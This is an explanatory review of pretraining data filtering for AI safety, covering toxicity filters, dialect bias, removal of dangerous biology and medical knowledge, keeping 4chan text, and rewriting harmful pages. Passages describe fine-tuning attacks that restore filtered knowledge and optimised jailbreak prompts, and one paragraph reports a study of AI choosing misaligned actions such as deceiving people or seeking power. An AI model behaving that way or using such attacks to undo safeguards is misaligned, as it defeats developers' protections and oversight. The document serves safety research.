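Data filtering removes harmful documents or tokens before a model trains on them. Its main attraction is that adding knowledge a model never learned takes more work than leaving out a guard classifier, which anyone running an open-weight model can do. The evidence for filtering is strongest where the harm depends on specialised facts, and much weaker for toxic language and for a model's readiness to help with harmful requests.

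### From word lists to classifiers

The simplest filters discard pages from blocked web addresses and pages that contain words on a list. C4, a public collection of web pages used to train many models, excludes every page that contains any word from the "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, or Otherwise Bad Words". According to *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026), most pretraining uses simple rules of this kind, which remove only a small amount of harmful content.

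A classifier can detect harmful pages that a word list misses and keep harmless pages that contain listed words. Developers train it on a labelled sample, much as they train a guard classifier. They then score every document in the corpus with it and remove those above a threshold. They can save computation by running the word list first and sending only the flagged pages to the classifier.

Companies publish little about how they filter. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025) surveys 55 technical reports on language models and sorts the filtering methods they describe into eight strategies. But *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) points out that the developers of leading models who mention filtering for harmful content don't give precise details of what they removed, how much, or how they checked the result. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes filtering for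 sexually explicit material and personal data. Beam's developers left most other harms to safety post-training and plan to add filters for individual harms later.

Even an accurate filter leaves a lot of harmful text in a large corpus. Suppose that 1% of a corpus of 600 billion tokens is harmful. A filter with 95% recall would miss 300 million harmful tokens. If its false-positive rate is 2%, it would also remove about 12 billion harmless ones.

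| Tokens | Before filtering | Removed | Left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 6 billion | 5.7 billion | 300 million |
| Harmless | 594 billion | 11.9 billion | 582.1 billion |
| All | 600 billion | 17.6 billion | 582.4 billion |

Harmful text falls from 1% of the corpus to about 0.05%, but 300 million harmful tokens remain. About two-thirds of the text that the filter removes is harmless. For a corpus of N tokens, where r is the harmful share, c the recall and f the false-positive rate:

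harmful tokens left = N · r · (1 − c)

harmless tokens lost = N · (1 − r) · f

Lowering the filter's threshold leaves fewer harmful tokens in the data but discards more harmless ones. If it raised recall to 99% and the false-positive rate to 10%, the filter would leave 60 million harmful tokens and discard 59.4 billion harmless ones.

Wrongly removing a page usually does less damage than wrongly refusing a user's request, because the web has plenty of other text to train on. But the errors are not spread evenly. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists cultural bias among the obstacles to filtering, along with cost, the web's many languages, and passages that are harmful only in some contexts.

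### Less toxic, but worse at recognising toxicity

Longpre, Yauney and colleagues ran the broadest test of toxicity filtering in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023). They trained 28 models of 1.5 billion parameters on different versions of C4 and the Pile, a public collection that includes books, research papers and code. For the toxicity experiments, they scored each document with Perspective and removed those that scored above a threshold. They also tried the C4 word list and an inverse filter, which removed the least toxic documents.

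The table shows their results for C4. The toxic output scores come from RealToxicityPrompts. The last two columns give the percentage change from the model trained on unfiltered text.

| Documents removed | Text kept | Toxic output, toxic prompts | Toxic output, non-toxic prompts | Toxicity detection | Question answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 84.6 | 41.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Toxicity above 0.95 | 97.7% | 84.3 | 41.9 | −0.7 | +0.2 |
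| Above 0.9 | 94.9% | 81.1 | 40.3 | −0.9 | −0.7 |
| Above 0.7 | 85.8% | 71.3 | 34.8 | −1.6 | −1.2 |
| Above 0.5 | 75.8% | 65.2 | 30.0 | −1.8 | −2.0 |
| Above 0.3 | 60.8% | 55.0 | 19.8 | −5.2 | −2.7 |
| Any listed word | 78.6% | 74.7 | 31.8 | −1.8 | not reported |
| Least toxic documents | 92.2% | 87.8 | 49.6 | +1.4 | +1.7 |

The strictest filter more than halved toxic output on non-toxic prompts but removed 39% of the training text. Filtering worked less well on the Pile, where the same threshold lowered the toxicity score on non-toxic prompts from 44.4 to 31.4. Perspective both flagged the text to remove and scored the output, so some of the improvement may come from errors shared by both steps.

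The filtered models were also worse at detecting toxicity, even though Longpre and colleagues fine-tuned each model on the detection task before testing it. With the strictest filter, the score fell only from 91.1 to 90.2 on ToxiGen, but from 84.2 to 75.6 on one round of DynaHate, a collection of adversarial examples of hate speech. A model that has seen little abuse in pretraining seems to struggle most with difficult cases, where a content moderator would most want help.

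Question answering got slightly worse in most subject areas, and in all seven at the two strictest thresholds. Longpre and colleagues say this may be because the filtered models had less text to learn from. The amount of text can't be the only factor, because a filter for writing quality that removed more than half of C4 raised the average score by 0.7%. The researchers trained only one model for each setting, so differences of a percentage point or two could be chance, and the steady decline from one threshold to the next is better evidence than any single figure.

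That quality filter also raised the models' toxic output, by 7% to 11% across four thresholds. This may be because the classifier was trained to keep text resembling Wikipedia and books, and the books in the Pile contained more profanity and sexual content than the other sources. But that can't fully explain the result, because removing the highest-quality documents also raised toxic output, by 9.7%.

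Longpre and colleagues recommend that, during pretraining, developers prioritize a model's ability to identify toxicity over reducing its toxic output, because post-hoc methods can reduce that output later. This advice is reasonable for a company that controls how people use its model, but less convincing for open-weight models, because users can undo the post-hoc measures.

### Whose text the filters remove

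Word lists remove some dialects far more often than others. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) compares C4 with a version made without the word list, using a model that estimates which variety of English a page is written in. The list removed these shares of the pages:

| Most likely variety of English | Pages removed |
|---|---|
| African American | 42% |
| Hispanic-aligned | 32% |
| Other | 7.2% |
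| White-aligned | 6.2% |

The filter was nearly seven times as likely to remove pages in African American English as pages in White-aligned English. The dialect model was trained on tweets and US census data, so it may misclassify some web pages, and it identifies dialect, not the author's ethnicity. The comparison also doesn't control for subject matter. Even so, the gap is very large, and a model using the filtered pages would be trained on much less African American English.

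The evidence on text about minorities is less direct. Perspective once rated "I am a gay man" as toxic. A filter built on such a classifier would tend to discard ordinary writing by and about gay people, presumably including some text from which a model could learn that "gay" is not an insult.

These losses affect the trained model. Longpre and colleagues cite two 2021 studies, one by Xu and colleagues and one by Welbl and colleagues, in which detoxification methods, including data filters, made models worse at predicting text from underrepresented communities. Welbl and colleagues also found that filtering a trained model's output with a toxicity classifier reduced toxicity more than filtering the training data. But in the experiments by Xu and colleagues, post-hoc filtering had the worst effect on those communities' text.

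Researchers have drawn opposite conclusions about filtering from C4. One team recommended against filtering because it had removed minority and non-Western English. Another found hate speech and sexually explicit text still in the dataset and called for more thorough filtering. A better classifier could reduce both problems, but changing the threshold reduces one and worsens the other.

### Filtering dangerous knowledge

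O'Brien and colleagues filtered out a narrower category of text, biology research that could help someone develop a biological weapon. They worked with proxy knowledge, meaning specialised facts that are related to such weapons but harmless enough for research. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens. The last 50 billion came from an *annealing* phase, in which developers finish pretraining on a mixture richer in high-quality text.

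The filter had two stages:

1. A language model extracted technical terms from 15,231 research papers on the target topics, and further checks reduced them to a list of 6,178. The filter flagged any document with at least two of these terms. About 92% of the pretraining documents passed without further review.
2. A small classifier, trained on about 198,000 labelled documents, read the flagged ones and removed those it scored above the threshold.

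The word list was designed to miss few target documents. On a labelled test set that included web pages, it caught 98% of them, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were target documents. The classifier was also strict, flagging any document whose estimated probability of being a target was above a threshold of just over 1%. Filtering the entire corpus with this two-stage process would have added 0.83% to the computation used for training.

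O'Brien and colleagues trained one model with a strong filter that removed every flagged document, which amounted to 8.4% of the pretraining documents and 9.4% of those in the annealing phase. For a second model, they used the classifier to keep some of the flagged annealing documents, so only 5% of the documents in that phase were removed. General ability hardly changed. Compared with the unfiltered model, the second model scored slightly lower on MMLU (44.7% versus 45.7%) and slightly higher on three other tests.

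Measuring what the models no longer knew was harder, because always choosing the longest of the four options on the standard multiple-choice test scores 46%. O'Brien and colleagues removed the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. On the remaining 868, the unfiltered model scored 43.2% and the two filtered models 34.7% and 33.9%. Guessing gives 25%, so the filtered models kept about half of the unfiltered model's margin over chance. When the models rated each option without seeing the others, the filtered ones scored about the same as guessing. This suggests that some of the remaining margin came from test-taking shortcuts.

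The most important result is that the filtered models withstood tampering better than models protected with circuit breakers. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the models on research papers about the target topics for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. Earlier defences had failed within several hundred steps or fewer. Benign fine-tuning on Wikipedia text left the filtered models' scores on the biology questions unchanged but quickly eroded the protection from circuit breakers.

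The attack needed little fine-tuning in absolute terms. It took about 17 hours on two processors and used only 0.06% as many tokens as pretraining. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who can run 100 steps can almost certainly run thousands more, but argue that the real obstacle is obtaining good data. The research data and tests they used cost more than $200,000 to create, so the filter makes tampering more expensive but doesn't prevent it.

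The filter in the earlier example left 300 million harmful tokens in the corpus, about as many as the attack used. Tokens scattered through pretraining won't have the same effect as tokens concentrated at the end, but a filter still needs very high recall to keep a model from learning a subject.

The filtered models could still answer questions about dangerous topics well when O'Brien and colleagues put a passage containing the answer in the prompt. Adding circuit breakers largely prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning and supplied passages together. This is a serious gap now that many chatbots can search the web. O'Brien and colleagues argue that the model may offer little extra help in such cases, because the user could have searched directly. That seems right for simple facts, but it is less reassuring for a stronger model that could combine and explain what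 it found.

They also tried to replace the missing knowledge with false information by adding deliberately incorrect documents to the annealing phase. This gave no convincing benefit over filtering alone. On several tests it raised the models' scores, possibly because the documents made the models more familiar with the subject's vocabulary, which helped them guess.

### Filtering individual tokens

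A document filter for medical knowledge has to keep or discard a whole news story about a football club, even if only two sentences cover a player's surgery. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed only the medical tokens. They wanted to remove medical knowledge while keeping neighbouring subjects such as biology. They used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge because their models, which ranged from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, were too small to have dangerous abilities worth measuring.

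They needed a label for every token, and labelling by hand would have been very slow, so they used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activations into thousands of features, many of them with a recognisable meaning. They selected about 600 features related to medicine and labelled a token as medical if at least two of them were strongly active. They also included neighbouring tokens with weaker signals in the same span, so that the label covered all of "insert the catheter" and not just the last word. They then trained a small classifier on 8.2 million labelled tokens and ran it over the pretraining corpus. On held-out web pages, the classifier reproduced the labels with an F1 of 0.89.

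Rathi and Radford compared two ways of filtering the marked tokens. The first, *loss masking*, leaves the text intact but omits those tokens from the training loss:

L = −Σ mₜ · log P(yₜ | y₁…yₜ₋₁)

Here yₜ is the token at position t, and mₜ is 0 if the classifier marked it as medical and 1 if not. Marked tokens stay in the model's input as context, but the model isn't trained to predict them. The second method, *removal*, uses the same loss and also replaces each marked token in the input with a placeholder.

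At equal damage to medical prediction, token filtering did less damage to biology than document filtering. To express the effect in terms of computing power, Rathi and Radford asked how much compute an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text equally badly:

compute slowdown = compute used by the filtered model ÷ compute an unfiltered model needs for the same loss

For the largest models, the slowdown on medical text was more than 7,000-fold with token removal and about 30-fold with document filtering. Both figures grew with model size. The 7,000-fold figure is probably less precise than it looks, because it seems to depend on extending the trend to models smaller than any in the experiment. Compute-optimal training scales roughly with the square of model size, so the largest model used only about 900 times as much compute as the smallest. Even with considerable error, the slowdown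 would still be larger with token removal than with document filtering.

Other tests gave similar results. The largest filtered models scored close to chance on two medical exams. They did slightly worse in biology, with no clear loss in other sciences or the humanities. When the models answered health questions in their own words, token filtering reduced correctness at least tenfold, and one answer described bone cysts as a type of bacteria.

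Filtering also made the knowledge harder to restore. Rathi and Radford fine-tuned their largest models on medical text until these models matched the unfiltered one. The model trained with token removal needed 13 times as many tokens as one treated with RMU, a leading method for making a trained model unlearn a subject. The model trained with loss masking needed three times as many, and the one trained with document filtering only 1.5 times as many. O'Brien and colleagues found a much larger advantage for document filtering, but they compared it with different defences and targeted a narrower subject. Medicine comes up in passing in many kinds of writing, whereas the facts they targeted are probably concentrated in research papers, where a document filter can find them.

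A filtered model still has to respond sensibly when someone asks about the missing subject. Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse health questions and answer ordinary ones, then tested them on new questions:

- The model trained with token removal refused health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable increase in refusals of ordinary questions.
- The model trained with loss masking refused slightly fewer health questions than the unfiltered model and still answered the ordinary ones.
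- The model trained on filtered documents refused ordinary questions almost as often as health questions.

So developers can still align a model on a subject they have removed, at least with token filtering. Rathi and Radford suggest that the model only has to tell familiar tokens from unfamiliar ones. In support of this, filtered models could separate medical from non-medical text almost as well as the unfiltered model but struggled to separate neurology from infectious disease. That difficulty would be a drawback for a developer who wanted the model to refuse questions about one of these fields and answer questions about the other.

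When Rathi and Radford randomly flipped some of the classifier's labels, even a small increase in errors made token filtering much less effective. Lowering the threshold to remove more text compensated for a weak classifier but hurt performance on other subjects. They warn that much larger models might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples the filter misses, which would reverse the favourable trend they found.

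A filter also removes knowledge that doctors, researchers and students need. Rathi and Radford propose releasing a filtered model to the public and a complete one to trusted users. The developer could make the complete model by training the filtered one further on the missing text. Filtering out a newly discovered danger is harder than adding text back, because the developer would have to train a new model, whereas it would only have to update a guard classifier.

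### Why facts may be easier to remove than dispositions

O'Brien and colleagues suggest why filtering seems to protect better against dangerous knowledge than against toxicity. Precise scientific facts appear in a small share of documents, and a model that isn't trained on them can't easily work them out. Toxicity and compliance with harmful requests are behavioral tendencies, which they call "propensities", and don't require rare information. A model can form an insult from words it learned in harmless sentences, and learning to follow instructions in general can also teach it to follow harmful ones.

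Rathi and Radford make a related point when explaining their refusal results. A model trained without medical data can recognise medical tokens because they are unfamiliar, but a model trained without toxic data has still seen most of the words in toxic text in other contexts.

The distinction is easier to see if a harmful answer requires both willingness and knowledge:

P(useful harmful answer) = P(model tries to help) × P(it knows enough, given that it tries)

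Suppose a model attempts to answer 90% of harmful requests and succeeds in 10% of those attempts. It then gives a useful harmful answer to 9% of the requests. Removing facts from the pretraining data lowers the success rate. For requests such as writing a threatening letter, however, the success rate stays close to 100% whatever the filter removes, so only making the model attempt fewer of them helps.

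O'Brien and colleagues tested their hypothesis on two instruction-following models from Maini and colleagues, each with 1.7 billion parameters, one of which was trained on data filtered to remove toxic and harmful text. The filtered model was only slightly more resistant to fine-tuning on harmful answers, and it was substantially more vulnerable to prompts containing examples of compliance. Circuit breakers helped both models. These results fit the hypothesis, but they come from a single pair of small models, and O'Brien and colleagues caution against applying them to large ones.

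The main rival explanation is that filters may miss more toxic text than dangerous biology, because toxicity depends on context while dangerous biology has a distinctive vocabulary. Evidence from image generators suggests that missed material may not be the whole problem. *No Safe Dose* (2026) reports that they produced unsafe images even when the filter could detect none in the training set, and that a different filter gave the same result. With real images in the training set, the rate of unsafe output was 23.1%. Later fine-tuning on only safe images raised the rate in every case. Language models could plausibly combine harmless parts into toxic text in a similar way, although findings about images may not carry over to text.

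Toxicity filtering can still be useful, since Longpre and colleagues more than halved toxic output on ordinary prompts with their strictest filter. The hypothesis is only that such gains don't hold up well against someone who tries to undo them. To test it properly, researchers would need to train one model on a corpus filtered for toxicity and another on the same corpus filtered for dangerous facts, with filters of similar recall, and attack both in the same way. The existing comparison uses models of different sizes, different filters and different measures of success.

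Maini and colleagues, and another team working at about the same time, had suggested from their own results that a model may need to understand harmful behaviour to avoid it. O'Brien and colleagues accept this for dispositions but not for precise knowledge, where the protection comes from the model's lack of that knowledge.

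## Keeping toxic text so that toxicity is easier to suppress

If a model has to learn about harmful behaviour in order to avoid it, developers might do better to keep toxic text in the pretraining data. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, tested a stronger version of this idea by adding posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum notorious for abuse, to a clean pretraining corpus. The resulting models were more toxic at first, but after steering or DPO they were less toxic than models trained without the posts.

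Lee and colleagues found that DPO bypasses a model's capability for toxic text without removing it. Partly because of this finding, Li and colleagues proposed keeping toxic text in the pretraining data. They reasoned that if safety training can't remove the capability anyway, a clearer internal representation of toxicity should make it easier to suppress. Longpre and colleagues had shown that models trained on filtered text are less toxic but worse at recognising toxicity. Li and colleagues instead studied how toxic a model is after developers apply post-hoc methods.

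### Superposition and entanglement

Researchers often treat the concepts inside a model, which they call features, as directions in the space of its activations. A space with M dimensions can hold only M directions at right angles to one another. A network can represent more than M features if their directions overlap, which is called superposition. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) demonstrates this in very small networks, but cautions that it is "very unclear what to generalize to real networks".

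Overlap makes steering less precise, because a shift along one direction is also a partial shift along every direction that overlaps with it. Li and colleagues define the entanglement of feature i as its largest overlap with any other feature:

Eᵢ = max over j ≠ i of |vᵢ · vⱼ|

The vectors vᵢ and vⱼ have length 1 and point along the two features' directions, so their dot product is the cosine of the angle between them. An entanglement of 0 means the feature is at right angles to all the others, and 1 means it lies on the same line as another. The formula uses the absolute value because opposite directions interfere as much as identical ones.

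Suppose a model has two dimensions for three features: toxicity, politics and sport. If it spaces them evenly, with 60° between neighbouring lines, each has an entanglement of cos 60°, or 0.5. It could also put toxicity at 90°, politics at 10° and sport at −10°:

| Feature | Entanglement, evenly spaced | Entanglement, toxicity set apart |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 0.50 | 0.17 |
| Politics | 0.50 | 0.94 |
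| Sport | 0.50 | 0.94 |

Removing one unit of toxicity changes the model's reading for politics by half a unit in the first arrangement and by only 0.17 in the second. The second is better for suppressing toxicity, but the model can now barely tell politics from sport. Some overlap is unavoidable. For N features in M dimensions, where N is larger than M, a result called the Welch bound sets a minimum for the most entangled feature:

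largest Eᵢ ≥ √((N − M) / ((N − 1) · M))

For three features in two dimensions, the minimum is 0.5, which the even spacing achieves.

### The toy experiment

Li and colleagues suspected that a model gives common features more room than rare ones. To test this, they trained small transformers with four layers and a four-dimensional residual stream. The training data came from three cyclic Markov chains, random processes that move between the same four symbols with different probabilities. Each chain contributed four distinct sequences, each counted as a feature. With 12 features in four dimensions, at least one must have an entanglement of 0.43 or more. The researchers made one chain rarer than the others by varying amounts and trained ten models on each data set.

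The features of the rare chain were more entangled than the others. As the chain became more common, their entanglement fell sharply towards the others' average of about 0.8. By analogy, toxicity in a heavily filtered corpus would overlap with more common concepts, and adding toxic text would separate it from them. But the entanglement of the rare chain's features only fell to about the same level as the others, and 0.8 is still a lot of overlap.

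*On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (Merullo et al., 2025) provides related evidence from real language models. It found that models are more likely to linearly represent a factual relation, such as the one between a country and its capital, if the two terms often appear together in the pretraining data. This is a correlation, and it concerns facts rather than toxicity.

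### From C4 to 4chan

For the main experiment, Li and colleagues pretrained versions of Olmo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters. They kept the amount of C4 constant and varied the share of 4chan text from 0% to 25% in steps of five percentage points, training two models with different random seeds on each mixture. The posts came from 4chan's /pol/ board, where racist, sexist and obscene remarks are ubiquitous, according to *Generative Data Refinement* (2025).

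All models trained on the same amount of clean text from C4, so those with more 4chan text also trained on more text overall, up to 25.7 billion tokens instead of 20.1 billion. In a separate comparison at equal token counts, the toxic text made little difference to general knowledge. MMLU scores stayed between 31.2% and 32.8%, compared with 25% for guessing.

To test whether 4chan text gives a model a clearer representation of toxicity, Li and colleagues compared the model without 4chan text to the model with 25%. For each attention head, they trained a linear probe to separate toxic from benign ToxiGen statements. The probes were more accurate on average in the model with 4chan text, but only by about one percentage point (95% confidence interval 0.67 to 1.18). That model also had more heads whose probes were especially accurate, which matters more than the average because steering acts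 only on the best heads. Among the 50 tokens closest to each model's toxicity direction, they counted about 11 toxic ones in the model with 4chan text and 6 in the other.

These results don't show that toxicity became less entangled, although Li and colleagues claim it did. They report cosines between features only for the toy models, and a probe's accuracy measures how well toxicity can be decoded, not how much it overlaps with other features. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) uses the term *linear superposition* when a linear decoder can recover features almost perfectly even though they are in superposition. A probe could therefore become more accurate while the overlap stayed the same.

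### Toxicity after steering

Li and colleagues then steered the models by shifting the activations of 30 attention heads, at three strengths. They drew 3,000 prompts each from ToxiGen and RealToxicityPrompts and scored the continuations from 0 to 100 with Perspective. To check for damage to general ability, they measured language-modelling loss (lower is better) on ordinary web text. They also tried a prompt asking for respectful, unbiased output.

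| Pretraining data | Intervention | ToxiGen | RealToxicityPrompts | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | None | 41.40 | 31.15 | 2.60 |
| Clean | Prompt | 32.12 | 31.00 | 2.62 |
| Clean | Weak steering | 36.30 | 24.83 | 2.63 |
| Clean | Medium steering | 28.31 | 20.41 | 2.72 |
| Clean | Strong steering | 19.82 | 13.33 | 2.88 |
| 10% toxic | None | 49.50 | 46.08 | 2.62 |
| 10% toxic | Prompt | 29.07 | 24.84 | 2.62 |
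| 10% toxic | Weak steering | 16.25 | 20.09 | 2.65 |
| 10% toxic | Medium steering | 8.19 | 14.28 | 2.85 |
| 10% toxic | Strong steering | 2.63 | 7.11 | 3.23 |

Before any intervention, the model trained with 10% toxic text did much worse than the clean model on both tests, but with every intervention its toxicity scores fell below those of the clean model given the same intervention. Weak steering cut its ToxiGen score by two-thirds and hardly affected the loss.

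Li and colleagues say that this weakly steered model beats all the baselines on toxicity and has the lowest loss, but their figures contradict both claims. On RealToxicityPrompts, the clean model with strong steering has a higher loss but a toxicity score of 13.33, well below the weakly steered model's 20.09. Three of the clean-data settings have a lower loss than the weakly steered model's 2.65.

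Comparing the two models at the same steering strength is misleading too, because the same strength disturbs them by different amounts. Strong steering raised the loss by 0.28 in the clean model and by 0.61 in the toxic one, whose perplexity went from about 14 to 25. It is fairer to compare them at the same loss. Straight lines between the clean model's results give a rough estimate of how toxic it would be at the losses of the weakly and moderately steered toxic model:

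| Loss | ToxiGen, clean (estimate) | ToxiGen, 10% toxic | RealToxicityPrompts, clean (estimate) | RealToxicityPrompts, 10% toxic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.65 | 34.5 | 16.25 | 23.8 | 20.09 |
| 2.85 | 21.4 | 8.19 | 14.7 | 14.28 |

Adding toxic text more than halves toxicity on ToxiGen at either loss. On RealToxicityPrompts, the advantage is about four points at the lower loss and almost nothing at the higher one. The benefit may be larger on ToxiGen because that test is about minority groups, whom posters on /pol/ often abuse, so the added text closely matches it. Li and colleagues also used ToxiGen statements in their probing experiment, which makes RealToxicityPrompts the more independent test.

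### Toxicity after fine-tuning

The DPO results better support the case for keeping toxic text, because they don't depend on a toxicity direction and the gains are large on both tests. Li and colleagues used general instruction data for supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model on example answers, and general preference data for DPO.

| Toxic share | ToxiGen, SFT | RealToxicityPrompts, SFT | ToxiGen, DPO | RealToxicityPrompts, DPO | Loss, DPO |
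|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 39.27 | 28.00 | 38.86 | 29.67 | 2.71 |
| 5% | 38.40 | 26.21 | 33.91 | 19.85 | 2.70 |
| 10% | 37.62 | 25.78 | 27.45 | 13.02 | 2.73 |
| 15% | 37.45 | 25.81 | 26.88 | 13.19 | 2.74 |
| 20% | 38.20 | 26.39 | 29.34 | 15.97 | 2.75 |

DPO barely changed the clean model's toxicity. A model with 10% toxic text in its pretraining data scored 13.02 on RealToxicityPrompts after DPO, less than half the clean model's 29.67, and its loss was only 0.02 higher. Strong steering reduced the clean model's toxicity to about the same level, but with a much higher loss of 2.88.

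After supervised fine-tuning, the 10% model scored only about two points below the clean one on both tests. But fine-tuning did erase the 10% model's initial disadvantage, lowering its RealToxicityPrompts score from 46.08 to 25.78.

It isn't clear why general preference data should reduce toxicity so much more in a model pretrained on data that includes 4chan. The model may represent toxicity more clearly, or it may have learned to associate toxicity with the distinctive style of forum posts. In the second case, training the model to write like a helpful assistant would suppress the style and the toxicity together, and the method would work less well if the toxic text were scattered among ordinary web pages. Li and colleagues could test this by adding equally toxic text from many kinds of sources.

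### How much toxic text, and what kind?

Toxicity under steering fell until 4chan made up 10% of the data and then rose, though it stayed below the clean model's level. A plausible reason is that extra examples stop improving the representation of toxicity at some point, while the model's tendency to write toxic text keeps growing. The best percentage is uncertain because, after supervised fine-tuning or DPO, ToxiGen scores were lowest at 15% and RealToxicityPrompts scores at 10%, and the two mixtures never differed by more than 0.6 points. Li and colleagues also chose 10% using the same results they report, which makes the method look slightly better than it would on new tests.

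They describe 10% as the best amount for their small models and advise developers to find the right amount for their own. In a corpus of 10 trillion tokens, 10% would be a trillion toxic tokens, while their largest mixture contained fewer than six billion. Larger models may need a much smaller share, since they have more dimensions for their features and are trained on more examples of everything, but nobody has shown how the best share changes with scale.

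The experiment also differs from the choice most developers face. C4 had already been through a word filter, so Li and colleagues compared filtered web text with filtered web text plus /pol/. Most developers would be choosing between the filtered web and the unfiltered web, which contains less, but more varied, toxic text. Li and colleagues say they give a "definitive" answer to whether developers should filter toxic data. Two models per mixture, at one size and with one source of toxic text, can't support that. More reasonably, they close by recommending that developers treat data selection as an empirical question and judge it by the model's behaviour after post-training.

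The evidence on harmful compliance is even weaker. Li and colleagues attacked the models with optimised prompts for 200 harmful instructions from AdvBench. Without steering, the attacks succeeded 80% of the time against the clean model and 82% against the model trained with 10% toxic text. Strong steering lowered these rates to 46% and 38.5%. The difference between the steered models is 15 prompts out of 200, which could be due to chance, and strong steering also made the model trained with toxic text much less fluent.

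### The risk of publishing such a model

If someone turns off the steering in an open-weight model trained with 10% toxic text, the model scores 46.08 on RealToxicityPrompts instead of 31.15. DPO is harder to remove because it changes the parameters, but later fine-tuning might weaken it. If models tend to return to their pretrained behaviour, as Ji and colleagues argue, a model that learned from 4chan has worse behaviour to return to. Li and colleagues did not test whether fine-tuning has this effect, and that is the most important missing experiment for open-weight developers.

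*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) describes the opposite approach, minimising a model's exposure to unsafe data, as the intuitive way to prevent it from learning harmful capabilities. The argument for keeping toxic text doesn't extend to dangerous facts, since, as Rathi and Radford found, a model can still learn to refuse questions on a subject that token filtering has removed.

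### Later evidence

Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment at a larger scale, but later studies test parts of the argument. Li and colleagues did not measure whether keeping toxic text increases social bias. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) describes an experiment with very small models and a corpus in which 3.39% of sentences were toxic or hateful. Removing those sentences significantly reduced bias and slightly harmed performance. Removing the same number of non-toxic sentences harmed performance just as much but reduced bias less. The models therefore performed worse because they had less text, which counts against what Li and colleagues suggested, that toxic text helps general ability by adding variety.

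Another result counts against relying on filtering alone. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* found that under ordinary sampling, 1.7-billion-parameter base models trained only on safe text were the least safe of those tested. The paper presents this as consistent with the findings of Li and colleagues. However, the safer models had trained on rewritten harmful text and examples of refusals, so the comparison provides little evidence about the value of raw toxic text.

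The closest parallel involves text about AI systems that deceive people or seek power. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) pretrained 6.9-billion-parameter models and asked them to choose between an aligned and a misaligned action in thousands of scenarios. Adding synthetic documents about misaligned AI, at about 1% of the data, raised the rate of misaligned choices from 45% to 51% on scenarios the documents covered. After identical supervised fine-tuning and DPO, the model pretrained on these documents made fewer misaligned choices than the model pretrained without them.

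Tice and colleagues suggest that the mechanism may be the same as in the 4chan experiment. The reversal isn't reliable, though. When they added such documents only late in pretraining, the extra misalignment persisted through post-training in some cases. They also trained only one model per condition, because each run took about 20,000 processor-hours.

Documents about AI systems behaving well had a much larger effect, reducing misaligned choices in the base model from 45% to 9%. Many of these documents describe an AI that considers a harmful action and then rejects it. A model may therefore be able to learn what harmful behaviour looks like without imitating it, if the text also shows why the behaviour is wrong.

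## Rewriting harmful text and adding refusals during pretraining

Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, built a pretraining corpus that covers harmful subjects but explains the harm. They used language models to rewrite unsafe web pages, turn the worst pages into conversations in which someone refuses a harmful request, and turn those conversations into articles about ethics. Their 1.7-billion-parameter model, SafeLM, gave fewer harmful answers than a model trained on the original pages, although its advantage after further fine-tuning is smaller than the paper's wording suggests.

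### One web page, start to finish

The pipeline first scores every document from 0 to 5 based on the worst content in it. That score determines how the pipeline treats the document.

| Score | Typical content | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing unsafe | Keep |
| 1 | Mild swearing, casual mentions of alcohol | Rewrite |
| 2 | Minor insults, amateur medical or financial advice, brief mentions of politics or religion | Rewrite |
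| 3 | Stereotypes, moderate violence, brief mentions of weapons or self-harm | Rewrite |
| 4 | Slurs, extremist beliefs, encouragement of self-harm | Turn into refusals and moral lessons |
| 5 | Hate speech, threats, instructions for illegal acts, private data | Turn into refusals and moral lessons |

These categories are broad. The word "damn" is enough for a score of 1, so text that scores 1 or 2 includes a lot of ordinary writing.

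GPT-4o-mini scored a sample of pages from FineWeb, a large public collection of web text. To score the rest, Maini and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-7B the same instructions, fine-tuned a much smaller classifier on the labelled sample, and kept the higher of the two models' scores for each page. In a test on held-out pages, this combination caught 95% of the pages that GPT-4o-mini had scored 1 or more, compared with 3% for a profanity checker.

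The combination was much worse at choosing the exact score, with an average F1 of 0.36 across the six scores. It scored many harmless pages above 0, and it scored a quarter of the pages that deserved at least a 3 below 3, so some pages that should have become refusals were probably rewritten instead. Other models the researchers tried made stranger mistakes. For example, Llama-3.1-8B gave a 4 to an article about a student's robotic sunglasses, citing self-harm and radiation exposure.

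One page in the corpus shows a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota. Its caption says that two of the Black victims are still hanging and the third is on the ground, and that such postcards were popular souvenirs. The caption doesn't condemn or explain the killings. Most of the remaining text is website clutter, such as an invitation to post a comment.

The postcard page presumably scored between 1 and 3, since Llama-3.1-8B rewrote it. For each page, the pipeline randomly picked one of twelve prompts for formats such as a podcast, a textbook chapter or a chat between friends. Under these prompts, the model had to keep the core ideas, explain why anything sensitive was sensitive, and make every sentence safe on its own. The postcard page became a conversation in which a child asks about the picture and a parent explains that lynchings often had to do with racism. The rewriting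 produced about 100 billion tokens.

The rewritten page is a better introduction to lynching than the caption, but it is less reliable as a record. The child describes people hanging from trees, which the original doesn't mention, and the published excerpt leaves out Duluth and 1920. Earlier prompts lost even more detail. The results improved when the researchers asked for a script a teacher could read aloud.

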